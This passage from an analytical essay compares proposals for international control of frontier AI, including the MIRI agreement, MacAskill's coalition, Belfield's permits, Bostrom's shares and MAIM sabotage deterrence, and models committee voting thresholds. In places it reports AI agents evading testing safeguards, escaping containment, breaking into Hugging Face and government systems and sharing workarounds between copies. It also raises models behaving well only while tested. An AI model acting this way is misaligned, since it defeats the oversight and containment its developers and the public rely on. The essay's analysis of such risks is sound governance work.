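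A dominant country accepted this, which is encouraging, but the bargain may not carry over to AI. American negotiators expected their technological lead to shrink, so they traded later influence for control over the early decisions, which they thought mattered most. MacAskill's treaty would be temporary too, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. If AGI had made the American lead larger by then, the United States would have little reason to give up votes, a possibility Forethought acknowledges. The allies would therefore be wise to get their vetoes at the start.

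US allies might have more to bargain with than the Europeans had in 1964. The United States could build satellites then without European help, but it now depends on the Dutch company ASML for the machines that make advanced chips. MacAskill suggests that allies could threaten to withhold such equipment or to start a rival project. He admits that many of these threats are far outside what governments would consider today, but he thinks this could change if they came to believe AGI was close.

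### China and the other outsiders

MacAskill leaves China out of the founding group because he presumes that the United States wouldn't accept its membership. He would encourage China to buy a stake, and he leaves Taiwan out, despite its importance to chipmaking, partly to make that easier.

It would still be a poor offer for China, which would have to hold back its own companies, now close behind the American ones, in return for votes that could never block a united group of founders. If China refused, it would lose AI-related trade with the members but be free to race them. MacAskill himself lists racing and conflict among the drawbacks of a plan that is less likely than a UN-led project to include China. He prefers the coalition because he thinks governments are more likely to agree to it, and because Security Council vetoes couldn't paralyse it. The MIRI agreement would be a better offer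 for China because it includes an equal veto, but it is even harder to imagine the US government signing it.

The plan also excludes most of humanity from the founding group, which MacAskill calls unjust. The reserved equity would give other countries some money, and perhaps some votes, but no way to stop the founders.

### A faster and more concentrated project

The project would probably bring AGI sooner. MacAskill wants it to fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, so that it gets well ahead of its competitors and can slow down at dangerous moments. He would gladly accept earlier AGI in exchange for more control over the pace, and he expects that AI systems could by then do much of the research needed to make their successors safe. Somebody who wants to prohibit superintelligence would object that the project speeds up the development they want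 to prevent.

The value of the trade depends on how long the lead would last. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, a rival with a tenth of the project's computing power would catch up in about two years, and one with a third would catch up in a year. Both estimates assume that the rival buys no more chips and steals nothing. Staying ahead would also be expensive. MacAskill expects that, on current trends, the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and he doubts that governments would easily agree to spend that much, let alone ten times more.

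Nine governments might also be too slow to keep a lead, or might manage the work badly. The American majority is meant to help, since most decisions wouldn't have to wait for the allies. But it would also let the United States start a training run that every ally opposed. Giving the allies a real veto over training would sacrifice some of the speed the plan depends on.

A successful project would put extraordinary power in one organisation. MacAskill replies that a coalition of democracies is less likely to become authoritarian than a single country, because every member fears domination by the others and will demand checks. This is a reasonable argument for preferring the coalition to an American government project. It is a weaker argument for preferring it to several well-regulated private companies, since no single group would then control the technology. MacAskill names the concentration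 of power among his main hesitations about that comparison.

More governments and more data centres would also give spies more targets. MacAskill proposes very strong security, and benefits for outsiders that would make stealing the weights less worthwhile. Intelsat gave its members free access to its inventions and technical data, but this project would have to share far less. A thief would need parts of the key from six founders to get a stored model, but might not need any after breaking into a data centre where the model was running. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, so its security would depend on the most careless host country as much as on the United States.

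## Position three: common standards and inspection, with blocking left to states

The MIRI agreement and MacAskill's coalition would both require governments to accept other governments' decisions about their AI projects. Supporters of a third position would let only national governments block AI projects. An international body would write standards, carry out inspections, and call states together when a model becomes dangerous.

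Governments have good reasons to prefer this arrangement. A national regulator can fine a developer, take it to court or send police to a data centre, whereas an international body would have to ask a government to do these things. A regulator can also act without waiting for a council to agree. And a government that refuses a dangerous project loses less if foreign regulators apply the same tests to its rivals, and if inspectors can confirm that they do.

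### The September Call

Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, launched an appeal for something close to this on 21 September 2026. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the signatories cite AI systems that had recently evaded testing safeguards and broken into real systems. They make three requests:

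- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment, and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should "explore creating" an institution that can set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

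Støre compared the institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). He also said that the most advanced models must develop at a pace that lets people keep control of them, as quoted in the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). But the Call gives nobody the means to set that pace. It is not binding, creates no agency and doesn't define the thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out.

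It also leaves open what should happen to a model that fails its tests. Companies can't make testing mandatory for their competitors, so governments would have to require it by law and decide whether to block models that fail.

Convening states would have a limited effect. Suppose evaluators find that a new model has crossed a threshold for cyberattacks, and the institution calls a meeting. The model already exists by then, and still only the developer's own government can order the developer to stop. Other governments would learn of the danger earlier, which would help them strengthen their defences, put pressure on the host government or keep the model out of their own markets. These measures would come too late if the model did its damage before the meeting.

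Testing before deployment would not have covered the prototype behind the Hugging Face break-in either, because OpenAI never intended to deploy it. In October, about 400 scientists signed a letter calling for containment standards and an incident registry. These would address the problem more directly, since containment failed during testing and OpenAI's staff had missed earlier warnings.

### Who signed

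The list published at the launch has 22 signatories, from 20 countries and the European Commission, with two from Finland. Press reports give different numbers. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) reported 21 countries plus the Commission in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, possibly because she counted Finland twice.

The signatories include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The United States and China, which lead in AI, did not sign, and neither did Britain, France, Japan or India. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* also lists South Korea as a non-signatory, and cautions that not signing doesn't necessarily mean a government opposes the idea.

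France is a good example. Seven weeks later it hosted the Paris Call. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the September appeal among the efforts that led to it. The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They also say that no state, company or international organisation can manage all these risks alone, which is a reason to divide the work between them.

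But the Paris Call did little to widen the group of governments. Of the six countries that Stanciuc lists as signatories, all except France had already signed in September. The ten companies that joined included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google or Meta. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's communiqué included no timetable or penalties. It also reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. If they do, a developer that fails one country's test might pass another's.

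UN Secretary-General Guterres supported the September proposal. According to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026), he urged UN members to explore the proposed institution and asked AI companies and safety institutes to share their expertise with the UN's scientific panel. In Bridgetown in November, he was still asking states to begin talks.

### What Altman and Amodei asked for

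The heads of the two leading American developers addressed the Security Council two days after the September launch. AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that both asked countries to set safeguards through the Council before AI became too powerful to control, and to prevent any one company or country from holding all the power.

Amodei was the more specific of the two, and wanted common standards to cover both misuse and loss of control. He did not ask the Council to stop dangerous models, but in June he had already called for governments to have the authority to do so, according to DPA's *Anthropic boss calls for government power to halt risky AI systems* (2026). His requests amount to the third position, which combines international standards with blocking by national governments.

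Altman's reported requests were more general, and he had once proposed something much stronger. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), he, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever argued that the largest AI projects would probably need an international authority, similar to the IAEA, that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. Its power over deployment would make it a veto committee. As steps towards it, they suggested that companies adopt some of its rules voluntarily and that individual countries then impose them. They also considered limiting how fast AI capabilities could grow each year. They did not want to stop superintelligence, because they thought that would take something like global surveillance and might still fail.

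These requests are some evidence that the danger is real, since companies rarely ask for more oversight of their own products. But common standards would bind their competitors too, and large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, told the Council the companies were right that preventing disaster could not be left to them. The United States opposed any new global structure, and China warned against technological blocs.

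### Belfield's national permits

Neither the diplomats nor the companies have explained in detail how national decisions would add up to international control. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, has done so. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, starts from national regulators, adds an international agency to monitor them, and uses the supply of AI chips to make countries cooperate. (The NPT is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.)

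National regulators would gain their powers gradually. Developers would first have to notify them of any frontier training run, which in 2024 meant one above about 10²⁶ FLOP. That threshold is a hundred times the ceiling in the MIRI agreement and a tenth of MacAskill's. Belfield expects it to rise, so that the rules cover only a few companies, each making one or two such runs a year.

The regulator would later require developers to provide a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, as operators of nuclear power plants must. In time it could require developers to get its approval before each run, which it would give only if they showed that the risks were low enough. This would be a permission rule applied by a national official instead of an international committee.

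The regulator could later require similar approval before a model is released. If independent tests did not show that the model and its safeguards were acceptably safe, the regulator could demand more tests or changes to the model. Developers would also have to protect their models against theft, because blocking a release achieves little if somebody steals the weights. Belfield reports that in 2024 no company reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, which is the level needed to keep out most cybercrime groups.

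Auditors would receive usage reports from the largest data centres to help them find unreported runs. They might also send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that didn't answer in time might be busy with an unreported run, and the check wouldn't show the auditor what the chip was computing.

Belfield's International AI Agency would check whether each country's regulation met common safeguards. He would build it from the existing network of national AI safety institutes, which would begin with joint evaluations and only later try inspecting data centres. The agency would also promote research and share the benefits of AI, which would give countries without frontier developers a reason to join.

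Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, states could not import advanced chips unless the agency had certified their regulation. Belfield thinks this pressure could work better for chips than for nuclear technology because chips have fewer suppliers. Each nuclear-related item under international export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three.

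### Certifying countries instead of projects

Robert Trager and colleagues had proposed a related system in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). Their international organisation would certify jurisdictions rather than license individual firms or models. States would then refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also refuse to sell chips to those jurisdictions. Belfield's system relies on a country's need for chips. The import ban would also use a country's need for customers, which would give other states some influence over a country that makes its own chips but sells its AI abroad.

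Either system could stop a project without any international vote on it. Suppose a developer in a certified country plans a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP:

1. The developer notifies its national regulator and submits a safety case.
2. If the safety case doesn't persuade the regulator, it refuses permission, and the developer can't legally start. No foreign government takes part in the decision.
3. If the regulator approves a run that breaks the common standards, or fails to notice it, international inspectors may discover the failure and report it.
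4. The international body withdraws the country's certificate.
5. States that export chips stop supplying the country, as they have promised to do. Under Trager and colleagues' proposal, other states also stop importing its AI products.
6. To get its chips and customers back, the government has to make its regulator enforce the standards, and the regulator halts the project.

A refusal at the second step could stop the run before it began. If the national regulator fails, the remaining steps might take months or years, and the developer could finish the run in the meantime. At the rate given earlier, about 34,000 H100 chips would complete a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. An embargo can't remove chips that the country already has, and better algorithms would let developers do more with them each year. An embargo would therefore slow the country down and might persuade its government to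 cooperate, but it would not by itself stop a government determined to continue.

Somebody would also have to decide when a country loses its certificate, so politics could return at the fourth step. If certificates expire unless inspectors renew them, a dispute over renewal would cut off a country's chips. If they last until member states vote to withdraw them, a country with enough allies could keep its certificate while its regulator ignored dangerous projects. Belfield and Trager's systems could work like a permission rule for whole countries in the first case and a stop rule in the second.

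The embargo also needs the exporters' cooperation. MacAskill's plan relies on chipmaking in four allied countries. Germany and the Netherlands signed the September Call, but Japan and South Korea did not sign at the launch. The United States, which designs the most widely used AI chips, was also absent. A certification system without the United States could restrict some supplies, but probably couldn't impose Belfield's agreement on the world.

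### Information without prevention

A body that can only inspect and convene may accurately describe a danger that nobody then stops. The developer's own government would be best placed to act, but it may want the project's economic or military benefits. Certification gives other governments a way to put pressure on it, but only if they are willing to lose trade, and perhaps access to the best models, to punish a powerful country for something that has not yet harmed them.

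In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Matthias Spielkamp of the German civil rights organisation AlgorithmWatch objects that an agreement would take years to negotiate, during which the companies could carry on. He would rather have the European Union and the United States enforce their existing laws, including those against hacking, with prison terms for executives or fines in the billions. This is an argument for national blocking without waiting for an international body. Governments could do as he suggests while negotiating common standards, but they should not use the talks as an excuse for delay.

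Supporters reply that an institution's authority can grow. The IAEA gained stronger inspection powers over several decades, and Belfield expects that early steps on AI would create pressure to close loopholes and stop countries from free-riding. A modest agency would at least have trained inspectors and some experience of data centres when governments became willing to give it more power. Without it, governments would have to build an inspectorate during a crisis.

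The reply is plausible, but Belfield says that the nuclear system took decades to establish and that the path for AI could be similarly long. The first steps can also be reversed. When he wrote in September 2024, a US executive order required developers to report very large training runs, but Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. Belfield's design also depends on frontier AI continuing to need enormous amounts of computation, and he concedes that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would weaken the case for it. If an agency took twenty years to gain the right to inspect data centres, dangerous projects might no longer need large ones by then.

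## Position four: no international body should hold a veto

Supporters of an international inspectorate hope its powers will grow over time, and the US government opposes such schemes partly for that reason. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2026 that international dialogue must not "drift towards global governance", according to Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN*.

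Kratsios bases his case on national sovereignty. Other opponents of a veto doubt that AI is dangerous enough to need one, or fear the committee more than the AI. Others think that rival states can already stop a dangerous project by threatening to sabotage it. This last argument assumes that some AI projects are dangerous, so it doesn't fit well with doubts about the danger.

### Regulation by elected governments

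Kratsios said that Americans' elected representatives would regulate AI for Americans, and that other countries should do the same for their own people. This is an argument about accountability. If Congress blocked a valuable medical model by mistake, American voters could vote out the politicians responsible, and a later Congress could reverse the decision. If a committee of fifteen governments made the same mistake, American voters could replace only their own government, and some of the others might never have faced a free election.

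This position is compatible with strict national rules. VOA reports that at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" but also said that AI had some bad elements and needed watching. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report that Trump said he and Xi Jinping both wanted regulations. That is consistent with his opposition to globalist regulation if he meant national regulations. Congress could even ban superintelligence within the United States, as the Democratic representative Yassamin Ansari wants.

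The sovereignty argument is weaker when the harm crosses borders. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports that OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government portal and several US government sites. Australians can't vote for the officials who regulate OpenAI. Their government could ban the company's products, but a ban wouldn't stop OpenAI from testing agents in an American data centre. If people should have a say over the risks they bear, Australians should have some say over this one, though not necessarily a veto.

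In a report written mostly by Chinese researchers for the World Internet Conference, Zeng, Wang and colleagues similarly argue that a single country can't easily constrain AI with its own rules, yet no country can escape AI's effects.

The United States also intervenes in other countries' AI development. On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defends America's lead as the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models. The restrictions in effect give Washington a partial veto over large Chinese projects, which it exercises alone. That veto may not last, because China, according to Bessent, is ordering few of the chips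 it is still allowed to buy as it tries to build its own, though he thinks it is probably many years behind.

### Doubts about the danger

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, sees recent AI incidents as engineering failures. He has long compared AI to the jet engine, which engineers made reliable through decades of design and testing. On this view, developers should respond to a break-in with better isolation, monitoring and software, and a committee that stopped their work would keep them from learning how to make later systems safer.

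Jensen Huang, the former chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, rejects warnings that AI could cause human extinction. Nvidia would lose sales under a cap on training, which is a reason to treat his view with caution, but the developers who issue the warnings have interests too. According to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*, Bessent criticised AI companies for putting the risk of catastrophe at 10% while lobbying for protection from liability. He implied that a company that believed its own estimate should not expect the public to bear the cost.

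If dangerous projects are rare, most of the projects that even a good committee blocks will be safe. Suppose one frontier project in a thousand is dangerous, and the committee's tests catch 90% of dangerous projects but wrongly fail 5% of safe ones. Out of a thousand projects, the committee would probably stop the dangerous one, but it would also stop about 50 safe ones, so roughly 98% of the projects it blocked would be safe. Some of those 50 might have led to new medicines or better ways of controlling AI.

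Someone who fears extinction could accept all these figures and still want the committee, so the disagreement is largely about whether anyone would be left to learn from a serious failure. Jet engines became safe because crashes killed the people on one aircraft at a time, and investigators could study the wreckage after each one.

The Hugging Face break-in gives LeCun some support, since OpenAI had been testing without its usual safeguards. But engineers don't usually have to contain a product that looks for ways around the containment and shares them with other copies. Calling the incident an engineering failure also doesn't settle how bad the next one could be, and governments license nuclear reactors even though a meltdown is an engineering failure too.

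### A committee that could be captured

A body that could stop every frontier project in the world would be extraordinarily powerful, and whoever controlled it might use it for other purposes. Its inspectors would need access to data centres in many countries, and somebody would have to force unwilling governments to comply.

The voting rule affects what a group would gain by capturing the committee. If projects need the committee's permission to proceed, the group can refuse its competitors and call the refusals safety decisions. If projects can proceed unless the committee votes to stop them, a group with enough votes can protect its own. Outsiders would find either abuse hard to prove, since much of the evidence about a model's dangers would be secret.

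The members could also lock in their advantage without breaking any rule. Under the MIRI agreement, a country that hadn't yet trained a model above the ceiling would have to rely on American and Chinese models while the ban lasted, and those two governments alone would decide when to lift it. MacAskill's coalition would go further, because its members would own the technology they kept others from building.

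This is a serious objection to both designs, but it is a weaker reason to have no committee at all. Without one, a few companies and their host governments would make the same decisions. A committee that could only refuse projects would have no powerful AI of its own to misuse, so it would be less dangerous than one that also developed AI. Its founders could require it to publish its reasons, give seats to countries without frontier developers, and let its powers expire unless members renewed them. However, an expiry date would give any government that wants to race a chance to end the restrictions by waiting.

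### Bostrom's alternative: shares for everyone

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes a way to spread the benefits of AGI without creating a new international authority. Private companies would develop AGI and let people and governments around the world buy shares in them. The host government would regulate the companies, probably much more closely than it regulates ordinary firms. Pension funds and sovereign wealth funds could also invest, so people abroad would receive some of the profits.

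The company and its host government would each have a veto over a project. Bostrom contrasts this with a government-run project, like the one that built the atomic bomb, where the government alone would decide whether to proceed. The model relies on existing institutions and doesn't need public money, so the companies and their investors might accept it more readily than nationalisation or closure.

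Two vetoes are safer than one only if the people who hold them make different mistakes. If a company and its government each independently refused half of all dangerous projects, a quarter would get through. But the two would probably see the same test results, and both would gain from a successful model, so they would often approve the same dangerous projects, and close to half could get through.

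Foreign shareholders in an AI company would have little power to stop a training run. A foreign pension fund with 5% of the ordinary shares would get 5% of the dividends and 5% of the votes. It could question the directors or sell its stake, but neither would stop the run. Owning shares would also give it a reason to hope the run went ahead.

Some opponents find it unfair that founders and early investors would make enormous fortunes from a technology that puts everybody at risk. Bostrom replies that governments could tax those fortunes, for instance by adding ten percentage points to the tax rate on incomes above $1 trillion, though his model would not work with rates close to 100%. Another worry is that open investment would give companies more money to build AGI sooner. Governments could avoid most of this by buying existing shares from other investors instead of new ones from the company.

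Bostrom's model doesn't particularly address an AI that tries to seize power on its own initiative, which he regards as a problem for every governance model. MIRI's researchers disagree, because a halt would prevent anyone from building such an AI. Bostrom's model better answers the fear that one government will monopolise AGI than the fear of AGI itself.

### Sabotage as a veto

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the great powers can already stop each other from developing dangerous AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer.

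Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that a state racing to build superintelligence first could dominate its rivals if it keeps control, and that the rivals may perish along with it if it doesn't. The rivals therefore have strong reasons to sabotage the project before it is finished, and a state that expects this should not start. The paper's authors call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which the threat of retaliation is supposed to deter nuclear attack. They believe MAIM already describes relations between the leading AI powers, because data centres are large and fairly easy to sabotage.

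A worried state would begin by spying on the project. It might then use hackers or insiders to secretly degrade the training run. If that failed, it might openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre or its power supply, with missile strikes as the last step. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to make these steps clear beforehand, build data centres away from cities, and allow enough inspection to reassure one another, so that the threat doesn't start a war by accident.

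Each state with capable spies and hackers would therefore, in effect, have its own veto over the largest projects. It could use that veto without convening a committee, and no ally of the host government could block the decision. This resembles a rule requiring permission from every great power. Countries that can't threaten sabotage would have no say.

Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack that is hard to miss. A state applying MAIM would have to attack before the disaster, based on its own estimate of how close a foreign laboratory was to superintelligence. Such an estimate would be difficult even with good intelligence, given that OpenAI's own staff missed early signs of the Hugging Face break-in.

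Sabotage can also fail. Suppose a rival has an 80% chance of detecting a dangerous project in time and, having detected it, a 70% chance of stopping it. The rival then has a 44% chance of failing to stop the project (1 − 0.8 × 0.7). A government that expected to dominate the world might accept those odds, and it could improve them by hiding data centres or spreading training over many sites. Even a successful attack would mostly just delay the project, because the developer could rebuild and resume from a stored copy of the model.

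The most forceful attacks are also the hardest to threaten credibly. A Chinese missile strike on an American data centre would be an act of war between nuclear powers, so the US government might doubt that China would launch one, and keep building. China would be more willing to use covert sabotage, but the United States could repair the damage without realising it was a warning. It might also mistake an ordinary fault for an attack and retaliate.

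It is hard to tell whether MAIM is working now, because there is no agreed threshold for sabotage. Companies keep training larger models, which could mean either that the threat of sabotage doesn't deter them or that no project has yet come close enough to provoke it.

A treaty could establish a prohibition. Deterrence might then help to enforce it, as in the MIRI agreement, but would be a poor substitute for it. According to VOA, Wang himself wrote in November 2026 that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. He wants researchers to change course and develop technology that gives people more autonomy.

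### China's position and its new organisation

China wants more international cooperation on AI than the United States does, and it wants the United Nations at the centre of that cooperation. But it has rejected slowing AI development and hasn't offered to let other governments stop its projects.

In July 2026 Xi called for greater awareness of AI's risks and for keeping it under human control, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). In the same speech he opposed stretching the idea of national security and putting one country's security above that of others. This was probably aimed at US chip restrictions, which the United States justifies on national security grounds.

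Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for the Chinese foreign ministry, was more explicit in October. He said every country had a right to the basic capacities it needed to develop AI independently and follow its own path, as Xinhua, the state news agency, reports in *Çin, yapay zeka işbirliği örgütüne daha fazla ülke katılımını olumlu karşılayacak*. Such a right would be hard to reconcile with a committee that could forbid a country's training runs. Guo's argument is also the developing countries' version of the fear of lock-in, since countries that are behind in AI don't want the leaders to decide how far they may advance.

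China's main initiative is the Shanghai-based World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed its founding agreement on 16 July, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended and said the next day that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

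曹 and 孙 (2026) report in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* that by 9 November the organisation had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement. China was still working to make the organisation operational. Казаков (2026) reports in *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* that the Russian government accepted the agreement on 18 November. SANA's *باكستان تنضم إلى منظمة عالمية في الذكاء الاصطناعي تقودها الصين* reports that Pakistan's foreign minister expects the first board meeting in mid-December. He said that about 50 countries had joined, well above China's count.

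The organisation plans to help its members share experience and technology, coordinate their national strategies and run joint research and education projects, according to Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*. None of these activities would let it stop a dangerous model.

Waico also does not include the United States, the other leading AI power. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit* reports that China's ambassador to Washington publicly invited the United States to join before the Shenzhen summit. China has also invited the European Commission, though Waico had no EU members when Zerkalo.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ* described the offer. The EU has already joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the supply chains for AI. If the two groups become rivals, countries may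 end up choosing between them more for access to chips and models than for safety.

### What Washington and Beijing have accepted

On 20 September, Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng negotiated for twelve hours in New York. They agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a line for reporting incidents. According to Qazinform, Bessent said the next step would be shared protocols for the most serious threats, including AI agents that nobody can control and non-state groups that use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

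The White House announced the results after Trump and Xi met later that week. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that the White House did not say which incidents would warrant using the line or what each side would have to tell the other. The two governments had still not settled the details by 19 November, according to Veja.

An incident line could be useful even without a veto. If an American AI agent escaped and attacked a Chinese hospital, Washington could tell Beijing that the attack was an accident and help to stop it. The line might also keep either government from mistaking a failure in a data centre for sabotage. But a government can only report what it knows, and it may hesitate to admit that one of its companies has lost control of a model.

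Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, but their public positions remained far apart. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi asked for cooperation to keep AI under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had still agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI.

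VOA reports that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. According to Xinhua's account, as quoted by Rediff, Xi asked for AI to remain under human control, but the account doesn't mention the military. The leaders did put other commitments in writing at the same summit. News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reports that they and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought".

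The missing text matters because Bessent described the agreement in two ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. Later in the interview he said that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. That is a much weaker promise, because it would let a general order an attack and leave AI to choose every target.

A human could also approve each decision without really making it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US research institute, told VOA that the Chinese military wants to use AI to decide faster than its opponents. He said commanders under pressure may come to rely on whatever the machine recommends unless governments define which decisions humans must make.

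## How many votes should it take to block a project?

Under the MIRI agreement, either of two governments could block a project. In MacAskill's coalition, it would take any four of the nine founders, or the United States alone. *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) describes how a committee of fixed size that requires more members to agree before it accepts a project will accept fewer bad projects but also reject more good ones.

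### Missed dangers and false blocks

Suppose a committee has *n* members and blocks any project that at least *k* of them object to. Each member objects to a dangerous project with probability *q* and to a safe one with probability *r*, and they all judge independently. The committee misses a danger if fewer than *k* members object, which has the probability

M(k) = Σ C(n, j) qʲ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = 0 to k − 1.

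It blocks a safe project if *k* or more members object, which has the probability

F(k) = Σ C(n, j) rʲ (1 − r)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to n.

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick *j* objectors from *n* members.

Suppose a committee has nine members who each recognise a dangerous project 70% of the time and wrongly object to a safe one 10% of the time. If one objection is enough to block a project, the committee lets a dangerous one through only when all nine members overlook the danger, which happens for about 2 in 100,000 dangerous projects (0.3⁹). But it also lets through only 39% of safe projects (0.9⁹), because every member has to approve.

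| Objections needed to block | Dangerous projects missed | Safe projects blocked | False blocks in a year with 20 safe applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002% | 61% | 12 |
| 2 | 0.04% | 23% | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0.4% | 5.3% | 1 |
| 4 | 2.5% | 0.8% | 0.2 |
| 5 | 9.9% | 0.09% | 0.02 |

A committee that requires three objections to block a project would do better than a single member deciding alone, who would miss 30% of dangerous projects and block 10% of safe ones. Compared with a one-vote veto, the three-vote rule would allow about eleven more safe projects a year, but it would also let through about one more of every 230 dangerous projects. A simple majority rule would almost never block a safe project, but it would miss one in ten dangerous ones.

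### How the best rule depends on the costs

The best number of votes depends on how common dangerous projects are and how much worse it is to miss one than to block a safe project. If a share *d* of projects is dangerous, a missed danger costs *D* and a false block costs *B*, the expected cost per project is

d · D · M(k) + (1 − d) · B · F(k).

The next table gives the *k* that minimises this cost for the same nine members. The ranges show how many false blocks would be as bad as one missed danger.

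| Best rule | If 1 project in 1,000 is dangerous | If 1 project in 10 is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Ban everything without a vote | over 20 million | over 177,000 |
| 1 objection blocks | 936,000 to 20 million | 8,400 to 177,000 |
| 2 objections | 45,000 to 936,000 | 400 to 8,400 |
| 3 objections | 2,100 to 45,000 | 19 to 400 |
| 4 objections | 100 to 2,100 | 0.9 to 19 |
| 5 objections | 5 to 100 | 0.04 to 0.9 |

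Each range is 21 times the one below it. An objection is seven times as likely if the project is dangerous as if it is safe, and an approval is three times as likely if it is safe as if it is dangerous, so one member switching from approval to objection multiplies the odds of danger by 21.

A safe project is about twice as likely as a dangerous one to receive exactly three objections out of nine. If one project in a thousand is dangerous, a project with three objections has roughly a 1 in 2,100 chance of being dangerous. The committee would be blocking it because even that chance was too high.

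The top row fits MIRI's case for a standing ban. Somebody who thinks a missed danger could end humanity might consider it worse than 20 million false blocks, and would then block a project even with nine approvals. Somebody who shares Yann LeCun's view that developers can learn from failures and fix them might consider a missed danger only as bad as a few hundred false blocks, and require four objections to block a project.

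### Members who make the same mistakes

Real committee members would not judge independently. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List) points out that members of a jury or expert panel often all see the same evidence, and that adding jurors doesn't help if that evidence is misleading. A veto committee would have the same problem if all its members relied on the developer's test results.

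Suppose the model in one out of ten dangerous projects behaves well during testing, so the project's file looks exactly like a safe project's. Each member's chance of recognising a danger falls only from 70% to 64%, but under the three-vote rule the committee misses almost 10% of dangerous projects instead of 0.4%. Nearly all of the increase comes from the misleading files.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured shared errors among AI systems. They had 28 language models accept or reject factual claims, mathematical solutions and computer programs whose correctness was known. Their theory splits each committee member's judgment into a part shared by all members and a part specific to that member, and a correlation measures how much the shared part matters. This correlation averaged about 0.6 between openly available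 models from different families. It was typically almost 1 between repeated answers from the same model, so running one model nine times gives hardly more information than running it once.

Nobody has measured the correlation for a committee of governments. If it were also 0.6, the nine members in the example would do much worse.

| Objections needed | Dangers missed, independent members | Dangers missed, correlation 0.6 | Safe projects blocked, independent members | Safe projects blocked, correlation 0.6 |
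|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002% | 4.4% | 61% | 34% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 14% | 5.3% | 13% |
| 5 | 9.9% | 26% | 0.09% | 5.8% |

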